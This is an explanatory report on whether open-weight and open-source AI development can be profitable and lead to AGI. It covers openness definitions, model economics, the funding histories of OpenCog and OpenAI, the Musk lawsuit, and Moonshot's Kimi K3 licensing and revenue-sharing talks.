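# Can open-source development pay for itself and lead to AGI? How commercial incentives shape open and closed AI

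## What do "open source", "profit" and "AGI" mean in this argument?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies say they aim to build it, and they already sell products based on the systems they have developed along the way, chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the leading companies sell access to their best models without publishing them, while other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. People disagree about whether developers who publish their models can cover their costs, and whether their work can lead to AGI. Some think openness is compatible with a healthy business, while others think only proprietary models bring in enough money. Still others think the pursuit of money diverts research from general intelligence, however developers release their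 models.

AGI has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes it as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". "Almost all" is a much higher bar than "most". A system that drafts contracts and writes software better than professionals, but cannot be trusted to run a long project, might meet only the lower bar. Some people in the industry instead think of AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which excludes work that nobody pays for. The definition affects the argument about money because a lower bar would presumably take less time and money to reach.

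### Degrees of openness

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model by running it on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the weights private, publish them, or publish them along with the code and data used to make them, so "open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. The table uses the seven levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The example of a fully open model comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

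| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model in-house | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through its owner's application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software, usually for a fee | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with further training, through the owner's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
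| Open weights | Download the model, run it and alter it | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the limits of a licence | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

The top four rows are all closed models in the ordinary sense. A user sends text and gets text back, but cannot tell whether the answer came from a single model or from several models with filters before and after. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a workable test for an open-weight model. The developer must provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. In practice, labels vary, and Smith and colleagues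 class OpenAI's gpt-oss models as only "partially open", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts them as open-weight.

Journalists and companies often call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants more than a download. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. These freedoms mean little without the right materials, so the definition also requires three things of the developer:

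- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can find or buy any that is available. It does not always include the data itself. The Open Source Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where the law may allow a developer to train on records but not to share them. A developer must share whatever data it legally can and describe the rest in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients'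 records. The organisation also argues that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data.

FOSS Force (2025) reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens still rejected the definition a year after its publication. The article listed the main complaints: the definition does not require open training data, the term "open source" may not apply to AI at all, and stretching the term that far would make it meaningless. The first complaint rests on the view that data is to a model what source code is to a program, because the weights encode statistical properties of the data. The Open Source Initiative rejects this analogy because people write source code line by line, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training. The volunteers who helped to draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for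 someone who wants to modify a system. This answer is reasonable for modification, but weaker for anyone who wants to reproduce a model exactly or find out what it learned from.

Even the milder standard excludes nearly all the models that get public attention. When volunteers tested the definition, five models or model families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, all from companies, failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none of them included the data recipe the Initiative still asks for. Fully open models do exist. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and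 training code of a national model. But the companies whose finances are in question here seldom release such models, so most evidence about "open source" as a business is evidence about open weights.

Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a permissive licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the organisation notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that this does not make them open-source AI.

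The distinction between weights and recipe matters for the economics. A competitor selling answers from another developer's model needs little from that developer beyond the weights and permission to use them. A laboratory trying to build a better model from scratch would gain far more from the data and training code. A developer that publishes only weights may therefore lose much of its pricing power while withholding much of what other researchers could learn from. However, *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) argues that even partly open resources can transfer technology, cut costs and build skills, whether or not they meet any definition of open source.

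### What a model costs

A developer pays first to build a model and then to run it. The research and training cost the same however many people use the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and its cost rises with the number of requests because every answer uses chips and electricity.

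Ordinary software also has a large fixed cost, but hardly any running cost. A firm that has written a spreadsheet program can supply another million customers for almost nothing, whereas a chatbot firm needs more machines to answer another million people's questions. Software companies typically keep 60 to 80 per cent of their revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts the figure for OpenAI in late 2025 at about 30 per cent.

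When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it still pays for research and training, but whoever runs the model pays for inference. That may be a user with their own hardware or a host, which is a company that runs models on its machines and sells access. The developer doesn't pay to serve people who run the model elsewhere, but it doesn't collect fees from them either. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, as with software, but running the model still costs money. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge.

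### Gross margin, run-rate revenue and operating profit

Suppose a small AI company sells $100 million worth of answers in a year. It spends $60 million on inference, $25 million on sales, administration and the staff who run the service, and $50 million on research and training. Its gross profit, which is revenue less the direct cost of serving customers, is $40 million, and its gross margin is 40 per cent. Its operating profit is what remains after all the costs of the business, including research. In this case, it is a loss of $35 million.

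Run-rate revenue scales a recent period up to a full year. If the company's sales grew from about $4 million in January to $15 million in December, it can announce a run-rate of $180 million, although it earned only $100 million that year. This isn't dishonest, but the company would earn $180 million in a year only if sales stayed at December's level for twelve months. Sevilla and colleagues give OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 as over $20 billion, against $13.1 billion earned in the year.

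The same three authors estimated whether one generation of models had paid for itself. Between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 in December, they put OpenAI's total revenue at $6 billion and its inference costs at $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of around $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. The calculation excludes research and development, on which OpenAI had spent about $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5's launch. By this estimate, the models did not earn back their development costs before a successor replaced them. The numbers rest on press reports and some guesswork, such as the assumption that 40 per cent of stock compensation went to staff who run models. The estimated margin before research therefore ranges from a loss of 30 per cent to a profit of 10 per cent. Attributing research to a particular model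 is harder still, since failed experiments and earlier models fed into GPT-5, and GPT-5 will feed into later ones.

"Profitable" can thus describe answering requests, a single model over its lifetime, or a whole company in a given year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that each model earns back its own costs, while the company loses money because it is already paying for the next, larger model. Sevilla and colleagues found less support for this than the two chief executives imply, though they do not think losses at this stage make the models a bad investment. Whether a company reports a profit also depends on accounting rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company also reported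 a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to a rise in the share price that forced it to revalue convertible notes. Neither figure is wrong, but cash flow and operating profit are much better guides to whether selling AI can pay for research.

### Two claims and three questions

The claim that open AGI and profit are compatible can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that an open AGI project can itself be profitable, meaning that revenue from its open models, direct or indirect, covers inference, staff, research and training. The weak claim is that an organisation can do open AGI work and earn money from something related.

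Meta illustrates the difference. In October 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, a newsletter on the AI industry, judged that Meta "makes no money directly from either". Meta can afford this because it makes its money from advertising. The case fits the weak claim but does not support the strong one. The weak claim is almost too easy to satisfy if taken literally, since any rich enough business could fund an open laboratory as a hobby. It becomes interesting when the open work helps the business that funds it, because the owner then has a reason to continue when money is short.

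Three questions run through the dispute, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Openness pays for a firm if the firm earns more, or loses less, than it would have by keeping the model closed. An open developer can therefore make a profit and still have given up money. One that makes a loss might have lost more if it had put the model behind a paid interface that nobody chose.

Whether openness can fund work at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, depends on scale. If the imaginary company above cut its research spending to $10 million, it could report an operating profit of $5 million. It would be a sound business, but nowhere near able to develop a model that costs hundreds of millions.

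Openness could advance the field even if all the gains went to people other than the developer. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same research, puts their share of use at 20 per cent, measured by the volume of text processed. Low prices would produce either gap even if every open developer were solvent, so the gap does not show that openness loses money. Heavy use also does not show that research is moving faster, since most of that use may be routine work that a closed model would have done at a higher price.

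## How did the first open AGI projects expect to be paid for, and what happened?

Between 1998 and 2001, the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel had 45 people working on AGI at his company Webmind. At his next company, Novamente, he and his colleagues funded their AGI research by consulting and by building parts of their system into products that each did one narrow task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message he sent to a mailing list in December 2004, Goertzel (2004) complained that this way of funding AGI was "*massively* too sluggish". He wanted a small group of programmers and scientists who worked only on AGI.

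Novamente's non-profit arm was then trying to raise $80,000 for a version of the system that could control a body in a simulated world and talk to others there. The team hoped to finish it by the end of 2005. Goertzel expected a good enough demonstration to attract serious research funding, which would pay for a full-time team.

### OpenCog

In January 2008 the Novamente code became the basis of an open-source project called OpenCog. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit where Goertzel was director of research, sponsored several researchers and engineers. Google also paid students to work on OpenCog in 2008 and 2009 through its Summer of Code programme.

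The developers hoped to keep a commercial option open through the licence. In a message to the project's mailing list, David Hart (2008) favoured the Affero GPL. Under this licence, anyone who distributes a modified version of a program, or lets people use one over a network, must offer its users the source code. Hart also wanted contributors to grant the Singularity Institute rights in their code. The institute could then offer the same software on different terms to Novamente or any other company that wanted to keep its changes private. Other software firms have made money this way, but it only works if companies want the software enough to pay for those terms.

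There is little sign that licence fees helped pay for OpenCog. Goertzel did not include them when he listed the project's sources of support in October 2010. He listed expected funding for a handful of people for two years, some graduate students at Xiamen University who were using the software in robots, and a little work that Novamente still paid for through its client projects.

In the same blog post, Goertzel estimated the cost of rapid progress. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five for robotics and five to build virtual worlds. With testers, managers and others, the team came to 33. At $130,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year in an American city with moderate salaries. Hardware and an office brought the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Moving to Brazil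 or China and hiring more local staff might reduce the five-year total to $10 million. Goertzel expected the project to produce an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly to a request such as building something surprising out of blocks.

Salaries make up more than four-fifths of this budget, because Goertzel thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the difficult part was software. His design combined many components, including probabilistic reasoning and a method for evolving small programs. He estimated that about 40 per cent of it was finished. Commercial work had kept the project going, but the team had largely chosen which parts to build based on what Novamente's clients needed rather than what would make the best platform for AGI.

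Goertzel had spoken to several people who could afford the whole sum. Many respected the project but were not confident it would succeed, and an AI expert at their local university would probably have told them that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to change their minds, but he could not see how to produce one without the money. Investors had good reason to hesitate whether or not the code was open, because nobody had shown that the design would work. OpenCog's shortage of funds is therefore weak evidence about openness, and better evidence of how hard it is to finance a long research project whose first saleable result may be years away.

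### The 2016 petition and the argument about profit

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made a general case for open development in 2008. His paper *Open Source AI* gave three reasons, none of them financial. First, he worried about corruption, because people who design very powerful AI, or control the resources for it, are in effect acting on behalf of everyone but will be strongly tempted to act for themselves. Publishing the design lets others check on them. Second, he doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would remain friendly to humans as it developed, so he wanted as many people as possible to look for flaws in it. Third, he thought openness would make the politics of AI more cooperative. His evidence for this, which he called anecdotal, was his experience with Vis5D, a visualisation program he had released as open source in 1989. Its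 users turned out to be more generous and helpful than he had feared.

Hibbard expected advanced AI to need large resources. He thought democratic governments controlled more of these than any other institution, and that they would win a race to superhuman AI with an open-source design if the public demanded one. Taxpayers would probably fund the work under his plan, so profit would hardly matter.

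In 2016, Hibbard, Goertzel and several colleagues published an article and a petition calling for transparency in AI. Many commenters replied that AGI would be so profitable that big companies would inevitably dominate it and buy any small group that made an important advance. Goertzel answered in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that some people cannot be bought. He noted that the founders of OpenAI, which was then three months old, were already rich, and he called his own colleagues at OpenCog "crazy / idealistic". He argued that if such people made enough progress to start an open movement, it might grow fast enough to beat the large companies, as Linux had in some kinds of operating system.

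He also expected openness to produce better AGI. He thought commercial goals would lead a company's researchers to overlook promising directions, and that no company could afford first-rate teams for every peripheral part of a complex system. Academics and volunteers, he thought, might give those parts their full attention.

The reply deals with takeovers, but a large company can benefit from an open project without buying it, by using the published code and offering the developers higher salaries. Refusing to sell also doesn't pay for computers. Four days earlier, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, his answer to critics of the petition, Hibbard (2016) had predicted that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had. Those institutions would earn money from their AI and spend it on more intelligence, which would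 earn them more money. Later or weaker entrants would fall further behind. He was content for the winners to get rich as long as the public could see what they had built.

The comparison with Linux also fails if progress toward AGI depends on experiments that occupy thousands of processors at once, because expertise is then not enough. Goertzel thought that building AGI was like writing the core of an operating system, which takes deep expertise and which open-source programmers do well. But a volunteer can write and test a piece of an operating system on an ordinary computer.

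OpenAI was a doubtful example even at the time. Goertzel himself pointed out on a web page about the petition that OpenAI was starting with open-source development but had not committed to staying open in the long term.

### Tokens and a cheaper design

In 2017 Goertzel tried another source of money, selling digital tokens to the public through SingularityNET. The project, of which OpenCog was a founding member, was to be an open marketplace where AI programs from different developers could sell services to users and to one another. Demand for the tokens was several times the supply. Tokens let a project collect money before it has a product, from buyers who may hope to use the service or only hope that the price will rise. But a token sale raises capital, as a share sale does, and its success reflects what buyers expect to happen later. To support research year after year, the marketplace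 would need customers who pay for the services.

Numenta, a company founded by the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, based its ideas on the structure of the brain. Its successor, the Thousand Brains Project, gives away a learning system called Monty under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and sell it without publishing their changes. Numenta has also pledged not to enforce its patents on the underlying work. The project still files patents under the same pledge, to protect itself and its users from lawsuits. It has therefore given up charging for the software or the patents. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay justified the decision as a way to spread the benefits, find faults early and prevent a monopoly. None of this brings in money, but Clay also said that Monty, unlike large language models, did not need prohibitive amounts of money or computing.

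If the design were cheap to develop, small grants or one patient donor could pay for the whole project. Work on Monty has not shown that such a design can reach general intelligence, and Clay said its present abilities are far from the powerful technology the team hopes for. Another contributor to the discussion objected that many of Monty's uses would be in robots, which need factories and supply chains that only rich organisations have. In that case, a business built on Monty might be expensive even if the software were cheap to develop.

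### OpenAI as a non-profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 with much richer supporters than Goertzel had found. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit whose research was "free from financial obligations". OpenAI would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Amazon Web Services and others had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

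OpenAI's founders were considering secrecy, on grounds of safety, before they were short of money. Their launch announcement, reproduced that day in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, said AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", which is less than a promise to publish everything. The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out the condition about safety. Altman had already told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, went further in an email reproduced in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. He wrote that as the group got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed.

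Money became a problem for OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails about this to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. It chose them to use against him in court, so they may give a one-sided picture of the negotiations. The technical estimates in the emails are more reliable, since Sutskever wrote them years before the lawsuit to persuade colleagues to spend money.

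In February 2016 Sutskever thought that powerful ideas from top people mattered more than massive clusters of computers, but by June 2017 he had changed his mind. Universities had been able to compete with Google because a large cluster let a company run more experiments, but not larger ones. New methods for linking hundreds of processors then made it possible to run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and thought that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. Each of OpenAI's own experiments on a simplified version of the video game Dota 2 used more than a thousand processor cores.

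A month later he gave figures. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors and needed 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Its hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Donors could fund the first year's expansion but not spending on that later scale. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's statement that the non-profit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, far less than the $1 billion the founders had announced. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while Google's laboratory DeepMind had total expenses of $442 million.

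Competition was a separate reason for secrecy. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018. More money would solve the problem of cost, but a laboratory that wanted to stay ahead would still have a reason to withhold its work.

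The founders agreed that they needed a company but disagreed about who should own it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the chief executive job, and the others refused. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he told them they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### The capped-profit company and the closing of the models

In March 2019 the founders set up a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit kept control. OpenAI (2019) said it needed capital to pay for computing and to attract and keep talented staff. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and members who held one could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the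 mission.

The company had hardly any business. It was working only on new technology, not products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return once it had created safe AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and has now invested over $13 billion in total, nearly a hundred times what the non-profit had raised in donations.

OpenAI had begun to withhold its models a month before the new structure, which did not oblige it to keep them closed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the full version until November because people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a paid interface. It said the income would help pay for research, that most outsiders would struggle to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI did not even disclose the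 model's size or how it had trained it, citing competition and safety.

The stated reason for withholding GPT-2 concerned safety alone. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI also had investors, paying customers and rivals, and all of them gave it reasons to keep its models closed. Its explanations cannot show which reason would have been enough by itself. Safety cannot account for everything, however, because OpenAI did sell GPT-3 to the public, and a paid interface both limits misuse and brings in revenue. (OpenAI published open-weight models again in 2025, though not its most capable ones.)

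In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap on profits and end the non-profit's control of the company, because it said it needed more investment. Former employees objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In April 2026 all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. The foundation's stake has fallen from 26 per cent at the restructuring to 22.5 per cent. Microsoft owns 23.3 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The company has filed to sell shares to the public, but Altman does not expect the sale to happen before 2027.

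### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit mission he had given money to support. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI responded that it had spent Musk's $38 million as he intended, and that he was jealous and regretted leaving (Axios, *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, 2026). It also argued that it had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

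The jury in Oakland, California, found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged its donors. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his complaint that the verdict sets a precedent for looting charities. The trial made much evidence public, but the result does not settle whether a laboratory founded on donations and a promise of openness may lawfully become a closed business.

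### The strong and weak claims

None of these projects properly tested the strong claim, because none tried to fund frontier research with revenue from open models. OpenAI had nothing to sell when it was most open, and by the time it had a product, it had decided to charge for access and keep the weights private. Its history is good evidence that donations could not cover the computing its founders thought they needed, but much weaker evidence that an open business would have failed, since OpenAI never tried to run one.

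Novamente and OpenCog support the weak claim. For years a small company earned money from related work and spent some of it on AGI, which it developed openly after 2008. But clients largely determined which parts of the system were built. At OpenAI's scale, this arrangement would have required far more income, from an owner who did not need to charge for the model itself.

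## How can a company earn money from a model it gives away?

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer charge people for having the model. It can still charge for the computing that runs it, for skilled work, for a better model it kept private, or for permission to resell it. It can also give the model away to increase sales of something else, or rely on a backer who does not need the model to earn anything. Companies often combine these approaches. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, has tried most of them with its Kimi models.

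### Hosting the model

The obvious customers are people who want to use the model without running it themselves. They pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it charged $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens the model produced. Sending it 50,000 tokens of documents and getting a 5,000-token answer would cost 22.5 cents.

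Customers pay for a model they could download for free because running it themselves would save them very little. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Analysts cited in a Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, thought few customers would run it on their own machines because of the computing costs. Nearly everyone will therefore rent the model from a host, but that host need not be the developer. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Many of these companies do not resell Moonshot's service. Together AI and DigitalOcean, for example, run K3 on their own processors, according to a Tencent Tech article published by Wallstreetcn as *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.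 Such a host has no training costs to recover, so it can profit at a price that would leave the developer nothing for research.

A permissive licence lets other companies host the model and sell access to it, so the developer has to rely on practical advantages. One is a short period as the only seller before it releases the weights. Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform from 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. It did the same with K3.1 Pro, which it began selling on 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were out by 5 November.

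Customers also pay for speed and reliable capacity. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster for twice the price. After it released an earlier model, K2.5, some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayment guarantees to secure priority computing, even though the weights were free, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). But a developer that is short of chips loses this advantage when demand is highest. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch, and once the weights were public, customers it turned away could go to another host.

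Publishing a model's weights may bring customers to the developer's own service. Cheng reported in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* that Moonshot's paying users worldwide quadrupled within days of K2.5's release. This was Moonshot's own account to investors, and a strong closed model might have attracted a similar number. Some customers will use another provider however good the service is, because they do not want to send sensitive data to a Chinese company.

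### Installation, customisation and support

A company can give a model away and charge for the labour and expertise needed to deploy it. A bank or hospital, for example, may want a model on its own machines and will pay engineers to choose the hardware, connect the model to its records and adapt it to its work. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile for investors, reports that Moonshot's engineers help organisations such as AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud deploy the company's models.

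Any competent contractor can download the same weights and offer the same service. The developer's staff know the model better because they trained it, but others can learn. To offer K3, DigitalOcean had to choose hardware, adjust its software and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. A host can also do the customisation. Moonshot said that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged “kimi”*).

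This kind of income grows only as fast as the company's staff. If each project left $200,000 after wages, a developer would need 2,000 projects a year to cover $400 million of research and training. The work can provide enough income for a small company, as it did for Novamente, but clients then have a large say in what the engineers build.

### Open core

Software companies use the term "open core" for a product with a free basic version and paid extras. An AI developer can do something similar by publishing its smaller or older models and charging for its flagship. Customers who need the best performance pay for the flagship, and other hosts cannot offer it because they do not have its weights.

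Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes how Alibaba explored offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, which would bring in revenue and get users accustomed to the platform. OpenAI also kept its most capable models closed when it released open-weight models in 2025.

The free model has to be good enough to attract users but weak enough that some of them will pay for the company's flagship model. If another developer gives away a model as good as the flagship, customers can get the same quality from any host, and the company must improve the flagship or lower its price.

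Open core is therefore a closed business that uses open models to find customers. It may be an excellent way to fund research, but it does little to support the strong claim that an open AGI project can pay for itself. The company withholds its most capable model because that model earns the money, and it would have the same reason to withhold AGI. Promising to publish each flagship model after a delay would be a compromise. Moonshot's delays of less than two weeks reduce openness very little, but they are too short to protect many sales.

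### Licences that charge large hosts

A developer can also publish its best model and use the licence to charge the companies that resell it. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2", which brought publicity but no fees.

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, also gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, distribute, sell, run and further train the model. The important restriction applies to "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving a third party access to the model, or to further training of it, in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A paid API is the standard example. The definition excludes finished products that use the model only within particular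 features, and services that only pass requests to another host.

A company that runs such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve consecutive months. Revenue from any source counts, so a retailer with $1 billion in sales would be over the limit even if its hosting subsidiary earned only $1 million. The company then needs the agreement before it uses K3, or any model derived from it, "for any commercial purpose", not just hosting. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

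The rule about displaying the name still applies, with the same limits. Neither requirement applies to internal use, or to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a host that Moonshot has certified. The table shows how the licence would apply to some invented users.

| Invented user of K3 | Does it need a separate agreement? |
|---|---|
| A hospital group with $3 billion in revenue that runs K3 only for its own staff | No, because this is internal use |
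| A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue that sells access to K3 | No, until its revenue passes $20 million |
| A legal software firm with $60 million in yearly revenue that runs K3 inside a contract-checking feature | No, provided customers can reach the model only through that feature |
| A cloud company with $500 million in yearly revenue that sells access to K3 | Yes |

Moonshot negotiates a fee with each host rather than setting one in the licence. These agreements can include terms that the public licence does not. For example, Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence has no such ban, and it isn't clear from Databricks' terms whether Moonshot asked for it.

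K3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because a large host has to ask permission from Moonshot, which can refuse or name a price. Releasing all the training data and code would not change this. Moonshot does not claim that K3 meets the definition, and Willison credited the company for consistently calling it "open weight". K3's licence also differs from the dual licensing that David Hart proposed for OpenCog, because it gives a large host no free option, even if the host shares its changes.

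Other Chinese developers have made different choices. The table is based on Wallstreetcn's comparison from the end of August 2026.

| Developer and model | What the licence requires of large commercial users |
|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Hosts above $20 million in group revenue need a separate agreement |
| Alibaba, new Qwen models | Large hosts, and large providers of coding or office assistants, need separate commercial permission |
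| MiniMax | Commercial users above a certain revenue need written permission |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | Hosts above $10 billion in group revenue must pass a security review |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | No extra condition (MIT licence) |
| Tencent, Hy4 preview | No extra condition (Apache 2.0 licence) |
| StepFun, Step 3.7 Flash | No extra condition (Apache 2.0 licence) |

Unlike Moonshot's terms, Alibaba's cover makers of applications as well as hosts. Z.AI's condition seems to be about security, since it affects only the largest cloud companies and does not mention a share of revenue.

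### The revenue-sharing talks

On 26 August 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3 on their clouds. According to three people familiar with the talks, Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 services. It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. In July, Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced that it would share revenue with Moonshot, but did not disclose the split.

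Moonshot's talks with the three large companies were at an early stage. The companies had not yet agreed on how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, or how it would check the number of tokens sold. These questions are harder for a large cloud company than for a specialist host. A big customer may sign a discounted yearly contract, worth tens of millions of dollars, that covers storage, databases and several AI models. Moonshot and the cloud company must then agree on how much of that payment belongs to K3. Moonshot also needs usage records to check what it is owed, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

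China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported on 3 September that the discussions were still going on. Moonshot was asking for 30 per cent, but the three companies had not agreed to pay anything.

By 30 July, Microsoft's customers could use K3 without waiting for Microsoft to reach a deal with Moonshot. Fireworks offered it on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems. Some large companies would not accept that, which gives Microsoft a reason to run K3 on its own machines. But because other customers can use K3 through Fireworks, Microsoft would lose less by refusing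 Moonshot's terms.

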